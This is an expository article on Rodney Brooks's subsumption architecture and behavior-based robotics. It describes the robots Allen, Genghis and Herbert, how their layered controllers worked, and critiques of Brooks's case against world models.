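# Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture and behavior-based "nouvelle AI"

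## How Allen, the first robot, was controlled in layers

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and later led the mobile robot group at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1986 he published a method of controlling robots called the subsumption architecture. Several control layers run at the same time, each linking sensors to motors, and higher layers can override the signals of lower ones. No central program decides what the robot does next. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) used this method to argue against mainstream AI research, which treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols, and called his alternative "nouvelle AI". Other laboratories took up the broader idea, now called behavior-based robotics, of building a robot's control from interacting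 behaviors, units that each turn sensor readings into action. Brooks's own work in this field began with a wheeled robot named Allen.

### The design Brooks set out to replace

Gat (1998) recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most AI researchers in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The sensing part turned raw readings into a world model, a stored description of the robot's surroundings. A planner used the model to compute a plan, which the robot then carried out. Brooks (1991) named this the sense-model-plan-act framework in *Intelligence Without Reason*.

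The best-known example is Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970. Brooks described how it worked in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991). A person typed a goal on a teletype. An offboard computer analyzed pictures from the robot's black-and-white television camera and merged what it found into a model written in formal logic. A planning program called STRIPS derived a sequence of actions from that model. Other programs broke the actions into small movements, using a bump bar and odometry, which estimates a robot's position by counting the turns of its wheels.

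Brooks attributed Shakey's success to its rooms. They had evenly colored, carefully lit walls with dark baseboards, so the vision program could find the corners and correct the drift in the odometry. They contained only a few large blocks and wedges with a different color on each face. Even so, he conceded that twenty years later no mobile robot, his own included, had matched Shakey's full performance in a more ordinary setting such as an office.

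One pass through the cycle could take one to five minutes or more. The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle, was slower still. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) complained of its "excruciating slowness". The program needed 10 to 15 minutes to take and process the pictures for each lurch of about a meter, and Moravec reported that a 20-meter indoor course took about five hours. In one outdoor run the cart steered around two obstacles and hit a third, partly because the shadows moved while the computer was working, which spoiled its model of the scene. A person walking through a room could spoil a model in the same way.

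Noise made things worse. Every sensor reading and every wheel movement carries some error, and a robot that places everything on one global map adds these errors up. Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, pointed to Hilare, a French robot with infrared beacons, wheel encoders and a laser range finder. Its builders still had to let observed objects break into pieces and shift within the model to keep the map consistent. Brooks also objected to the chain itself. If any module fails or runs late, everything downstream of it fails, and he compared such systems to diamonds, which a single flaw ruins. Animal brains he compared to balls of mud. Evolution keeps adding lumps, and a brain that loses one is still a working, slightly less capable ball of mud. (He had taken the comparison from Joel Moses, who used it about programming languages.)

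### Levels of competence

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, started from four requirements.

- **Multiple goals.** A robot inspecting railroad ties must get off the track when a train comes, and must keep its balance while doing so.
- **Multiple sensors.** Their readings overlap, contain errors and often contradict one another, and the robot has to act anyway.
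- **Robustness.** The robot should go on behaving sensibly when a sensor fails or the surroundings change drastically.
- **Extensibility.** New abilities need new processing power, or the old abilities slow down.

The usual design divides the control problem into stages, and the robot cannot run until its builders have made every stage. Brooks instead divided the problem by the robot's observable behavior. He listed eight levels of competence, each including the ones before it.

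| Level | What the robot can do | State in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects, moving or still | working |
| 1 | Wander aimlessly without hitting things | working |
| 2 | Explore by heading for distant places that look reachable | partly working |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes | not built |
| 4 | Notice changes in the "static" environment | not built |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and perform tasks with them | not built |
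| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world | not built |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust plans accordingly | not built |

The list includes maps and plans. In 1986, Brooks called map making "of crucial importance" and wanted a robot that modeled the world in three dimensions. He made his general argument against such models later.

A layer is the group of modules that raises the robot from one level of competence to the next. Brooks's group first built the level 0 layer as a complete control system and debugged it thoroughly. Their rule from then on was "We never alter that system." The next layer can read data from inside the layer below and inject its own data there, but the lower layer keeps running as before. Brooks argued that this arrangement meets all four requirements. Layers can pursue separate goals at once, and each can use whichever sensors suit it.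 A new layer can run on its own processor. If an upper layer produces nothing in time, the lower ones still control the robot, though less competently.

In practice the group bent the rule a little. The level 0 module that turns the robot has an extra output that indicates whether the robot is busy. Only level 2 uses it, so the designer of the bottom layer already had some idea of what the third would need. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) admitted he was "not completely happy" about a similar output.

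### Modules, suppression and inhibition

Each layer is a network of small modules, which Brooks later called augmented finite state machines (AFSMs). A finite state machine is always in one of a small number of states and moves between them when specified events occur. Brooks's machines are augmented with timers and with registers, which hold values. In a given state, a module can send a message, change a stored value, use a test to choose between two next states, or wait for a message or a timer. No module in the 1986 simulations needed more than eight states.

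The modules are small. Avoid, for example, waits until it has received both a force, computed from nearby obstacles, and a desired heading. It adds the two and sends a motor command only if the resulting movement would last at least a second. Then it goes back to waiting.

Modules communicate only by sending messages over fixed wires. They share no memory, and no module confirms that a message has arrived. Each input holds one message, so a new message overwrites the previous one even if the module hasn't read it. Brooks wrote in his 1986 paper that messages get lost this way "quite often". Losing a sonar message matters little, because the sonar module in the 1985 code sends a new one every second.

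Higher layers take control through two kinds of extra wire. A suppression wire connects to a module's input and, for a set time, replaces the messages that would normally arrive there with its own. An inhibition wire connects to a module's output and blocks its messages for a set time without replacing them.

The fixed override times caused trouble at first. In the 1985 code, a single message could hold one wire for 1.5 seconds and another for 15. Before the robot set off toward a goal, one module blocked the lower layers for two seconds, and Brooks noted that the robot could not avoid an approaching object during that time. By 1990 the group had changed the mechanism so that, as Brooks described it, a module had to send messages continuously to keep control of a wire. The clocks on most of the robots ticked every 0.04 seconds and each override lasted two ticks, so a higher module that stopped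 sending lost control in less than a tenth of a second.

### Allen, layer by layer

Allen was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with three wheels that steered together, a ring of twelve sonar range sensors and two cameras. A Lisp machine, a workstation for the programming language Lisp, simulated the network of modules from across the room. The 1986 paper describes a radio link between the machine and the robot, but *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) describes a cable.

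The **Avoid** layer moves the robot away from approaching objects and stops it before it hits something ahead. The Sonar module discards invalid readings and maps obstacles by their distance and direction from the robot. This map holds only the current readings and goes to two modules, Collide and Feelforce. If Collide finds an obstacle directly ahead, it sends a halt signal to Forward, the module that drives the robot straight on. Feelforce treats each detected object as pushing the robot away, with a strength that falls as the square of the distance, and adds the pushes into a single force. When that force passes a threshold, the Runaway module sends a command to the Turn module, which turns the robot and then hands over to Forward.

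Brooks held that these two tactics together tolerate badly calibrated sonars and a wide range of force formulas. His own revisions give that some support, since the force in the 1985 version fell much more steeply, with the fifth power of distance, but the modules around it did the same jobs.

The **Wander** layer adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander generates a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid combines that heading with the force from Feelforce, and its command suppresses the one from Runaway. Collide still works unchanged.

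An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the sum works. Suppose one obstacle stands 1 m ahead and another 2 m to the left, and let an obstacle at 1 m push with strength 1. The one ahead then pushes the robot straight back with strength 1. The one on the left pushes it to the right with strength 1/2², or 0.25. With only the bottom layer running, and a low enough threshold, the robot would turn almost completely round and retreat. Now let Wander supply a pull of strength 2 at 45 degrees to the right, which amounts to 1.41 forward and 1.41 to the right. The totals are

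- forward: 1.41 − 1 = 0.41
- right: 1.41 + 0.25 = 1.66

and the direction with those components lies about 76 degrees to the right. The robot still goes roughly where Wander pointed it, but swings wide of the obstacle in front. Move that obstacle to half a meter and its push rises to 4. The forward total becomes −2.59, and the robot backs away to the right.

**Explore.** When the robot has stood idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook blocks Wander and starts a search for a corridor of free space. The Look module rejects poor candidates and passes a good one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid in place of Wander's. Avoid adjusts these headings around obstacles just as it adjusts Wander's, so the robot rarely follows the path that Pathplan set. The Integrate module therefore adds up the robot's actual movements, and Pathplan issues corrections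 until the total is close to the goal. Integrate measures movement only from the wheels, so it can't account for slippage.

This top layer kept a goal and a running estimate of position, so it was more than a reflex. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks called Allen "almost entirely reactive" with a non-reactive layer on top. Both parts used the same kind of module, as Brooks stressed, and the wiring did not mark a boundary between them.

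### What happened when it ran

The first tests took place in simulation because the robot was not ready in August 1985. The simulator added a random error of up to 5 percent to every turn and every forward movement, and it let sonar beams glance off walls and fail to return. Under the first two layers, the simulated robot wandered without hitting anything. With the third layer added, it followed two corridors, avoided a square obstacle on the way, and ended near but not exactly at its goals. A special module supplied exact descriptions of the corridors, so the robot did not have to find them.

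The real Allen then spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. It hit nothing, although Brooks added that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. With only the bottom layer running, it found an open space and stayed there until someone came near. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. With all three layers running, it usually headed for the farthest point in the room, detouring around people who stepped in front of it and squeezing between closely spaced obstacles.

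A sonar error sometimes placed the goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove toward it until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall almost canceled out. The movement Avoid computed was then too small to pass its test, so it sent no command and the robot stopped. Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another corridor, without any module diagnosing the problem. It would have started the same search after a successful trip, and nothing in its design guarantees that the next goal will be better.

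A few hours without a collision is good evidence that the layers worked together on a physical machine, but much weaker evidence that they worked better than the older design. Brooks gave no count of runs and no comparison with a sense-model-plan-act robot in the same rooms, and he later remarked that control experiments were rare throughout robotics and AI. The Stanford Cart is an imperfect comparison because it worked from camera images, which took a great deal of computation, while sonar gives distances directly. Brooks thought sonar too poor for "truly intelligent interactions" and had planned for level 2 to find corridors by stereo vision. That module did not exist when the paper appeared, so a sonar corridor finder was used instead. Most of the computing also took place off the robot.

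Brooks's group soon showed how little computing the method needed. Tom and Jerry were identical toy cars with infrared proximity sensors in place of their headlights and tail-lights, three at the front and one at the rear. Each sensor gave a single bit indicating whether something was within range. Brooks reported that three control layers fitted on one programmable chip with 256 logic gates, which could run at a few hundred cycles a second. The bottom two layers made the cars avoid obstacles and wander, much as on Allen. The third drove a car toward any moving object it detected, while the halt reflex in the bottom layer prevented a collision, so the car chased objects but stayed slightly behind them. Flynn and Brooks presented this as the Lisp machine shrunk to a chip. However, the chip had an easier job than the Lisp machine because its inputs were single bits and its third layer followed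 moving objects, whereas Allen had a layer that chose a distant goal and tracked the robot's progress toward it.

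## What Genghis and Herbert could do, and where layering reached its limits

Allen and the toy cars only had to drive and steer. Over the next few years, Brooks's group applied the same method to two robots with bodies that were harder to control. Genghis had six legs. Herbert had wheels and an arm, and had to find soda cans around the laboratory and carry them away.

### Genghis, a six-legged walker

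*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a robot about 35 cm long that weighed about 1 kg and carried its own batteries. Its four processors had about 1 kilobyte of working memory and 10 kilobytes of program memory in total. Colin Angle, who later co-founded the company behind the Roomba, did much of the processor design.

Each leg had two motors, one to swing it back and forth and one to raise and lower it. The robot could roughly measure the force on each motor. It also had two whiskers at the front, two inclinometers to measure front-to-back tilt (pitch) and side-to-side tilt (roll), and six infrared sensors that responded to moving warm bodies.

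The group built the controller in eight steps. As with Allen's layers, each step produced a working robot without changing what was already built. The counts below are based on Brooks's description of the network.

| Step | What it adds | Machines added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stand up | Holds every leg in a set position | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Simple walk | Lifts and swings the legs in sequence | 20 | 32 |
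| 3. Force balancing | Eases off a leg that presses too hard on the ground | 12 | 44 |
| 4. Leg lifting | Lifts a leg higher on the next step after it meets resistance | 6 | 50 |
| 5. Whiskers | Lifts a front leg higher when a whisker touches something | 2 | 52 |
| 6. Pitch stabilization | Turns off force balancing on some legs when the body tilts steeply | 2 | 54 |
| 7. Prowling | Walks only when something warm is moving nearby | 2 | 56 |
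| 8. Steered prowling | Turns toward the movement | 1 | 57 |

Five machines, repeated for each leg, produce most of the walking. Two hold the leg's swing position and its height. A third pushes the leg down whenever it is up, and a fourth swings it forward whenever it is in the air. The fifth waits for a trigger message and then lifts the leg by overriding the third. A single trigger therefore produces a whole step, in which the leg lifts, swings forward, and comes back down.

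That step alone would not move the robot. The push comes from a machine called alpha balance, which adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. If the sum is above zero, it sends every leg a command to move back a little. A leg swinging forward through the air doesn't receive the command, because its own reflex suppresses it. If one leg swings forward 20 degrees, the other five each move back 4 degrees, which brings the sum to zero. Because their feet are on the ground, this moves the body forward.

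One more machine controls when each leg lifts. Brooks's group wrote two versions, both with a 2.4-second cycle. One triggered three legs at a time every 1.2 seconds, producing the alternating tripod gait common in insects. The other triggered a single leg every 0.4 seconds, from back to front.

Plain walking took 32 machines, 30 of them each local to a single leg. Brooks called the networks "completely decentralized" in his abstract, but the phrase in his conclusion, "very limited central coordination", is more accurate. The legs don't work out a gait themselves. A programmer put the order of the lifts into one of the two central machines, and swapping that machine changes the gait. Brooks offered Genghis as an existence proof in a dispute among biologists over whether insects control walking centrally or in the legs. Genghis proves that local reflexes can produce most of a step, but it can't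 settle where the rhythm comes from in insects, because its own rhythm came from a central machine.

Later work somewhat reduced the programmer's role. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, a paper from around 1990, Brooks mentioned an experiment with Pattie Maes in which a six-legged robot learned to coordinate its behaviors and walk, using negative feedback when it fell down.

### The obstacle test

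With only the first two steps in place, Genghis rolled and pitched heavily as it climbed over obstacles. Force balancing was a simple remedy. When a foot came down on an obstacle, the load on its motor rose and the leg gave way a little instead of tipping the body.

When the body pitched steeply, the legs at the low end carried more weight, so force balancing lifted them and the robot sagged further. The pitch machines in step 6 blocked force balancing when the pitch was steep.

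Brooks measured both steps on a flat surface with one obstacle 5 cm high. He recorded the inclinometer readings over 12 seconds and gave their standard deviations:

| Controller | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Simple walk | 3.592 | 0.624 |
| With force balancing | 2.325 | 0.451 |
| With pitch stabilization as well | 1.921 | 0.458 |

Pitch varied 35 percent less with force balancing and 47 percent less once pitch stabilization was in place. These reductions fit the design, but the test was very small. Twelve seconds covers only five gait cycles, Brooks did not report the number of runs, and a single obstacle is weak evidence for the rough-terrain walking that the paper credits to Genghis. The roll figures are even weaker evidence because each inclinometer divided a range of about 35 degrees into 16 steps of roughly 2 degrees, and roll varied by less than one step in every condition.

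Brooks described the last two steps but gave no measurements for them. Genghis sat still until a person walked by, and then moved forward a little. To turn the robot, the steering machine shortened the backward stroke of the legs on the side where the infrared sensors picked up movement. This addition let the robot follow a person who walked slowly. The steering machine sent the legs only a new stopping point for the stroke, with no information about people or targets.

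### Herbert, the can collector

Jonathan Connell, a graduate student in Brooks's group, took the idea of separate behaviors further than Brooks had. His 1989 thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes how Herbert ran more than 40 behaviors on 24 small processors. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes an earlier version of the arm's control system, which ran 15 behaviors on eight processors.

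The arm could reach both the floor and a tabletop, but it took about ten seconds to move from the bottom of its range to the top. Its gripper always pointed straight down. An infrared beam ran between the two fingers, switches on the fingertips detected contact, and two more infrared beams crossed about 2 inches in front of the hand.

One grasp went as follows.

1. Other behaviors drive the robot up to something shaped like a can and stop it there. They send the arm no message. The arm starts because the wheels have stopped turning.
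2. The hand rises from its tucked traveling position to near the top of its reach, then moves straight down until the fingertips touch something, usually the table.
3. The contact makes the hand bounce up. It then moves forward and slightly down until it touches the table again, and so hops along the surface.
4. When either of the crossed beams detects an object, the hand moves toward it. When the object is at the point where the beams cross, the hand goes straight up instead. The two reactions together carry the hand just above the can and then forward, so that the can passes between the fingers.
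5. The can interrupts the beam between the fingers, and the hand closes. The same change in the beam freezes the arm for a while, because the fingers close slowly and the hand might otherwise move past the can.
6. The halt triggers retraction. The arm lifts the can nearly to the top of its range, pulls it straight back, and then moves to its parking position.

No module stores this sequence. Each behavior responds to what its sensors detect, and the change it makes in the world triggers the next. For instance, Connell could have connected the crossed beams to the fingers to signal where the can was, but he relied instead on the arm's movement to bring the can to the fingers.

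The retraction step was partly luck. Connell wrote it as a reflex to protect the arm if it got stuck, triggered when the arm stopped moving. He then saw that the arm also stops during every grasp, so the reflex would bring the can in without a new behavior.

Signaling through the world made Herbert flexible. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks pointed out that a person could hand it a can, and the arm would retract as if it had found the can by itself. But the hand would close on anything, and Connell mentioned the case where it had gripped a person's hand. The behavior for putting a can down handled this case too, since it opened the fingers when the wrist switch registered an upward force, which a person trying to shake loose would apply.

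Connell reported that the controller worked on the real arm, which could collect cans from tables and the floor without any detailed description of a can or the surface under it.

Herbert's whole task was harder than any one part of it, because the robot had to find a can, drive up to it, grasp it and bring it home without a failure in a single run. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the full task would succeed about 66 percent of the time. Herbert seems to have done much worse. Gat wrote in 1998 that the robot was "very unreliable" and that there was no record of its ever having completed a can retrieval flawlessly. A missing record is weaker evidence than a count of failures, but a successful retrieval would have been the obvious result to report for a robot built to retrieve cans.

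Connell's thesis was frank about the limits of the design:

- **No detours.** Without a map, Herbert could not work out another way around when its route was blocked.
- **Endless loops.** The robot could repeat the same actions indefinitely. A controller that keeps no record of what it has tried has no way to detect that it is trying the same thing again.
- **False signals.** A behavior that waits for some condition in the world will also respond when that condition arises for an unrelated reason. The wheels of a robot can stop for many reasons besides the presence of a can.
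- **Fixed priorities.** The wiring settled in advance which behavior won each conflict, whatever the circumstances.

The arm already contained an example of the last problem. One behavior reduced the grip when the fingers squeezed too hard, and it had priority over the behaviors that opened and closed the hand. This could have left the hand permanently stuck open or closed, so Connell had to make the behavior monitor the commands it was overriding and yield when one of them would relieve the force anyway.

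### How far the method scaled

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks asked how many layers a robot could have before their interactions became too complex to add more. By then his group had run three layers on a real robot and six in simulation. He also aimed to reach insect-level intelligence within two years.

Over the next two years, the number of parts grew from Allen's three layers to eight steps in Genghis and over 40 behaviors in Herbert. These counts somewhat overstate the method's success. Five of Genghis's eight steps added six machines or fewer, and the last added one. Connell reported that Herbert's behaviors worked together in the arm, but Gat described them as much less dependable across a complete task.

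Brooks named two outstanding problems in *Challenges*. He wrote, "We do not know how well they will scale", and said there were no tools for working out in advance how behaviors might conflict. Genghis had already run into the second problem when force balancing made a steep pitch worse. It had 57 finite state machines, few enough that the group could find such a fault by watching the robot and then patch it. Its successor, Attila, had three joints per leg, ten processors and more than 150 sensors. Brooks wrote that many of the difficulties he discussed came up while his group was trying to program Attila.

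Brooks set no test for the two-year goal, so nobody can say exactly how far the robots fell short of it. Genghis matched one insect ability, walking, and had a crude version of another, following a target. An ant also finds its way home and forages throughout its life without human intervention. *Challenges*, written after the two years were up, conceded that nothing built so far came close to "the dreams that many people hold dearly".

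The group then changed its target before it had built a robot with the full abilities of an insect. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) announced plans for a robot with vision, hearing and dextrous hands, all run by a large parallel computer, to understand human cognition. They expected it to learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience, and said that newly available computing power gave them the opportunity to try.

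### Gat's diagnosis

Gat, who worked on robots at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought that subsumption had hit a "capability ceiling" with Herbert, which no later subsumption robot had matched. He suggested that this was because the architecture has no means of managing complexity, and drew on a 1991 paper by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the method.

Hartley and Pipitone's main complaint was that subsumption is not modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so nobody can design the two separately, and a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of everything above. In Genghis, for example, the steering machine writes to a register inside the machine that positions each leg, and the whisker machines write to another register inside the machine that lifts the front legs. As Brooks said, he could add all this without changing the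 lower layers. But to rewrite the leg machines later, he would have had to keep those registers or rebuild the layers that used them.

They also found that communication through the world seldom helped, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. This is the same problem of false signals that Connell reported. Their last objection was that a low-level behavior should sometimes override a higher one.

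The MIT group had partial answers to some of these objections. Both Genghis and Herbert's arm used a third kind of connection, called defaulting, in which a new wire's signal gets through only when the original wire is silent. This handles the simplest cases of the last objection. Brooks also wrote a programming language, the Behavior Language, that let programmers activate and deactivate whole behaviors without seeing the fixed priorities underneath. Brooks and Paul Viola used it to copy a model of how lobster hormones make some behaviors more likely than others, and reproduced seven of the model's eight properties. Brooks's student Maja Matarić used it for a robot that built a map out of behaviors. These extensions made larger programs easier to write but did not provide a method for predicting conflicts.

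Gat pointed to two robots with a different kind of layering and a better engineering record. Tooth, finished in the summer of 1989, was 30 cm long and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Rocky III did something similar outdoors a year later. In both robots, a higher layer gave advice or input to the lower one, which still computed the result, whereas a subsumption layer replaces the lower layer's result with its own. Gat reported that the two robots ran "many dozens of trials without failing". He acknowledged that Herbert had attempted much more, since it had to find its cans with a vision system. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the two robots' reliability came from their layering and how much from their easier job.

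### The planner returns

Tooth and Rocky III could each do one task, and giving either a new one meant rewriting its control program. Around 1991, Gat's group, Peter Bonasso's and Connell's separately arrived at much the same solution. Connell built his version partly on subsumption.

Their three-layer architectures run three processes side by side. Gat distinguished them by what each one remembers:

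| Layer | What it does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Links sensors to motors in fast feedback loops | Almost nothing, and only briefly |
| Sequencer | Chooses which behavior the controller runs next | A record of what has happened so far |
| Deliberator | Makes plans and does other slow computation | Predictions about the future |

A stored model can stop matching the world, a problem that had troubled the sense-model-plan-act robots. But a robot that stores nothing depends on its sensors at every moment, and sensors fail. For example, sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle, so that the robot fails to detect the wall. A robot that remembers the wall from a second ago can still avoid it. Gat's rule was therefore to keep memory out of the fast loops as far as possible and to use it in the slower layers, for things the robot can track reliably.

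He described one such robot, Alfred, in detail. It was a foot wide and had a ring of twelve sonars, the same number as Allen. Its controller steered away from an obstacle on one side. If the obstacle was dead ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing left or right and waited for a higher layer to decide. In a 1993 contest run by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Alfred first had to escape from a cluttered office with three exits. The sequencer tried each exit in turn, with a time limit, and recorded which ones it had tried. A robot needs this kind of record to break out of an endless loop.

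In the second event, Alfred was placed in a maze with a complete map but no information about its starting position. It found a wall, followed it, and noted each turn until the sequence of turns matched only one place on the map. Then it planned a route through the possible locations of a coffeepot to the delivery point. It had no sensor that could recognize a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when it was close. Alfred came second in the first event and was the only robot to finish the second. One person had written all the contest code in three days. A single contest can't rank architectures, and Gat was describing his own, but Herbert had no comparable result on a complete task.

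Brooks argued against central planning partly by citing David Chapman's 1987 result that classical planning is intractable even in quite limited circumstances, meaning that the computation can become unmanageable as problems get larger. This is a serious obstacle for a robot that must plan everything, but it matters much less for Alfred, whose planner exhaustively searched one small maze while faster processes kept the robot from hitting the walls. Gat called this planner "trivial and uninteresting" and counted that in the design's favor. He thought the field had first assumed that planning was sufficient for intelligent behavior, and that some had then concluded, with no better reason, that it was unnecessary.

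In 1998 Gat described three layers as the de facto standard. The reactive bottom layer owed a good deal to Brooks, but the top layer was a planner, which he had argued against. Brooks has since judged his method by its use in industry, crediting the 1986 paper on his website with a "multi billion dollar impact every year" and noting that Unity and Unreal, two widely used video game engines, specify behavior with behavior trees. A behavior tree sets out explicitly which behavior runs and when, which programmers had to work out from the wiring in the original subsumption programs.

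## The case against world models, and its critics

Brooks saw subsumption as more than a way to program robots. In three essays, he argued that most AI research was based on a mistake about how intelligence works, though engineers could use subsumption without sharing his view of the mind.

### How the view hardened

Brooks wrote *Intelligence Without Representation* first, in 1987, then *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence Without Reason* (April 1991).

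Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective that reuses Brooks's title, points out that Brooks had himself worked on planning and symbolic reasoning in the early 1980s. In his 1986 paper, Brooks still called map making crucial, and in the abstract he announced a robot that would eventually map the laboratory's offices. A year later he called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems", which left room for something else on top of those parts. In 1990 he described the older approach as fundamentally flawed, but also found the two approaches somewhat complementary and put off the question of combining them.

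Some colleagues supposed that Brooks was exaggerating for effect and that he privately expected a hybrid to win. By 1991 he had denied this, writing, "That is not what I believe." He thought his approach could be extended to all of intelligence, including human intelligence, and that putting a planner on top of a reactive system only postponed the planner's problems. The three-layer hybrid robots that Gat described did rather better than Brooks's argument suggested.

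### Who does the abstracting

In 1987 Brooks gave the example of a symbolic program that might contain two facts about chairs, that a person can sit on one and that a person can stand on one. A researcher has already picked PERSON and CHAIR out of the scene and discarded everything else. Brooks thought this was the hard part, and that by doing it themselves researchers were "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search".

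*Elephants Don't Play Chess* adds that the right description depends on the task. In a classic planning exercise, a monkey must use a box to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of the world in terms of boxes, bananas and "aboveness". Brooks observed that a program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would need a quite different description. A vision system therefore can't deliver one symbolic description that suits every purpose.

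This criticism of the AI of 1987 is fair, but it also applies to Brooks's robots. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply published in the same journal volume as Brooks's essay, Kirsh (1991) considered a robot that has to go through doors. Its designer might look for a small feature that identifies doors from every angle, such as a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the proper relation. Kirsh called finding such features one of the hardest problems in building these robots. A designer who reduces a door to two corners has done the abstracting for the robot. Brooks's method does require the feature to work with real sensors, a constraint that the symbolic programs were not subject to.

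Jordanous mentions later robots that learn their own representations, such as what they can do with an object. The abstraction argument has little force against these robots because nobody gives them a ready-made symbol like CHAIR.

### The argument from evolution

Brooks also argued from the history of life. The dates below are his from 1990, and several differ from current estimates. The percentages are calculated from his dates.

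| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the first cells already past |
|---|---|---|
| First single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 29% |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 84% |
| Insects | 450 million | 87% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.9% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | over 99.999% |

Brooks concluded from this that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined that essence as the ability to move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

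The conclusion follows only if elapsed time measures difficulty, and Brooks's own dates make that assumption awkward. About 84 percent of the time since the first cells had passed before the first fish appeared. By this measure, the hardest step was getting from a cell to a vertebrate, which would imply that AI researchers should start with cell biology. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni raised a similar objection in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). As Jordanous recounts it, Etzioni suggested that one could equally well build the hardware of organisms and expect intelligence to follow. He also cited punctuated equilibrium, the theory that evolution consists of long periods of little change broken by short bursts. Brooks had used the same theory in *Intelligence Without Reason*, but to describe the history of AI.

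Kirsh offered another explanation for the rapid recent developments in the table. Culture transmits information much faster than genes do, so once people had language, each generation could begin with what the last had learned. The short time since then may therefore be weak evidence that reasoning is simple.

Brooks himself considered a rival reading, that symbols might have been the key invention, after which everything sped up, and that AI researchers can therefore skip the early stages and begin with symbols. He replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. This reply depends on how the robots performed, and that record was mixed. In 1991 he claimed that his robot Allen outperformed the Stanford Cart on comparable tasks, but conceded in a footnote that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's.

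Brooks also reported that Herbert reliably found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times, and once did the entire job from search to return. That single run contradicts Gat's later statement that no record existed of a successful retrieval, unless Gat knew of some flaw in it. Brooks blamed Herbert's limits on its hardware, because its chips came loose about every 15 minutes. Even so, one complete run is weak evidence against the symbolic approach.

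### Two hypotheses about meaning

In his 1990 essay, Brooks argued against the symbol system hypothesis, the view that intelligence works by manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world. As he described it, perception delivers symbols to a central reasoner, which handles them the same way whatever they mean. The meaning is supplied by an observer who knows what the symbols stand for, such as bananas. Brooks proposed instead the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and actuators, and he wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest."

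A robot whose symbols were tied to its sensor readings could satisfy both the physical symbol system hypothesis, which is about what thinking operates on, and the physical grounding hypothesis, which is about where the contents of thought get their meaning. Brooks allowed for this when he wrote that grounding provides the constraints that make symbols useful. He based his further claim, that a grounded system soon has no need for traditional symbols, on his laboratory's experience.

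*Intelligence Without Reason* gives two reasons why a body matters. First, researchers with a real robot can't assume that someone else will solve perception, and they have to face problems that a simulation can hide. Second, if symbols are defined only by other symbols, the definitions never end. Brooks held that only contact with the world stops this regress, and that without it "Everything is random symbols."

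Brooks also insisted, for the sake of honesty, on testing robots in ordinary, unmodified rooms from the start. Jordanous objects that this departs from Brooks's evolutionary model, because human surroundings grew more complex as humans did, and parents simplify the world for their children. Brooks's best defense is probably Shakey, whose success depended on the painted baseboards. He admitted that his own group had relaxed the rule by building an artificial lunar surface for its small legged rovers.

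Grounding led Brooks to his best-known slogan, that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs only to sense the right things often enough. He took an example from Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game. Pengi kept track of "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now" rather than a particular bee called Bee-27. The bee chasing it might change from one moment to the next, but this made no difference for escaping, so the program didn't need to tell bees apart.

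Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model" works well for whatever is within range of a robot's sensors. But the robot can't sense the next room from where it is, and it can't use its sensors to find out what would happen if it turned left unless it actually turns. Predicting the result of an action without taking it is a large part of what a world model is for.

### Toto's map

Matarić's map-building robot, Toto, needed information about the next room. It had twelve sonars and a compass. Matarić's *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* described its three layers of control. The bottom layer avoided obstacles and followed walls, the middle one recognized landmarks such as walls and corridors, and the top one made a map.

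The map began as a set of identical, unused behaviors. Whenever Toto came to a new landmark, an unused behavior became the one for that landmark and formed links to the behaviors for its neighbors. A person could then send Toto back to a landmark by pressing buttons. The behavior for the goal sent out a signal that spread along the links, adding up the distance. The behavior for Toto's current place selected the direction with the shortest total.

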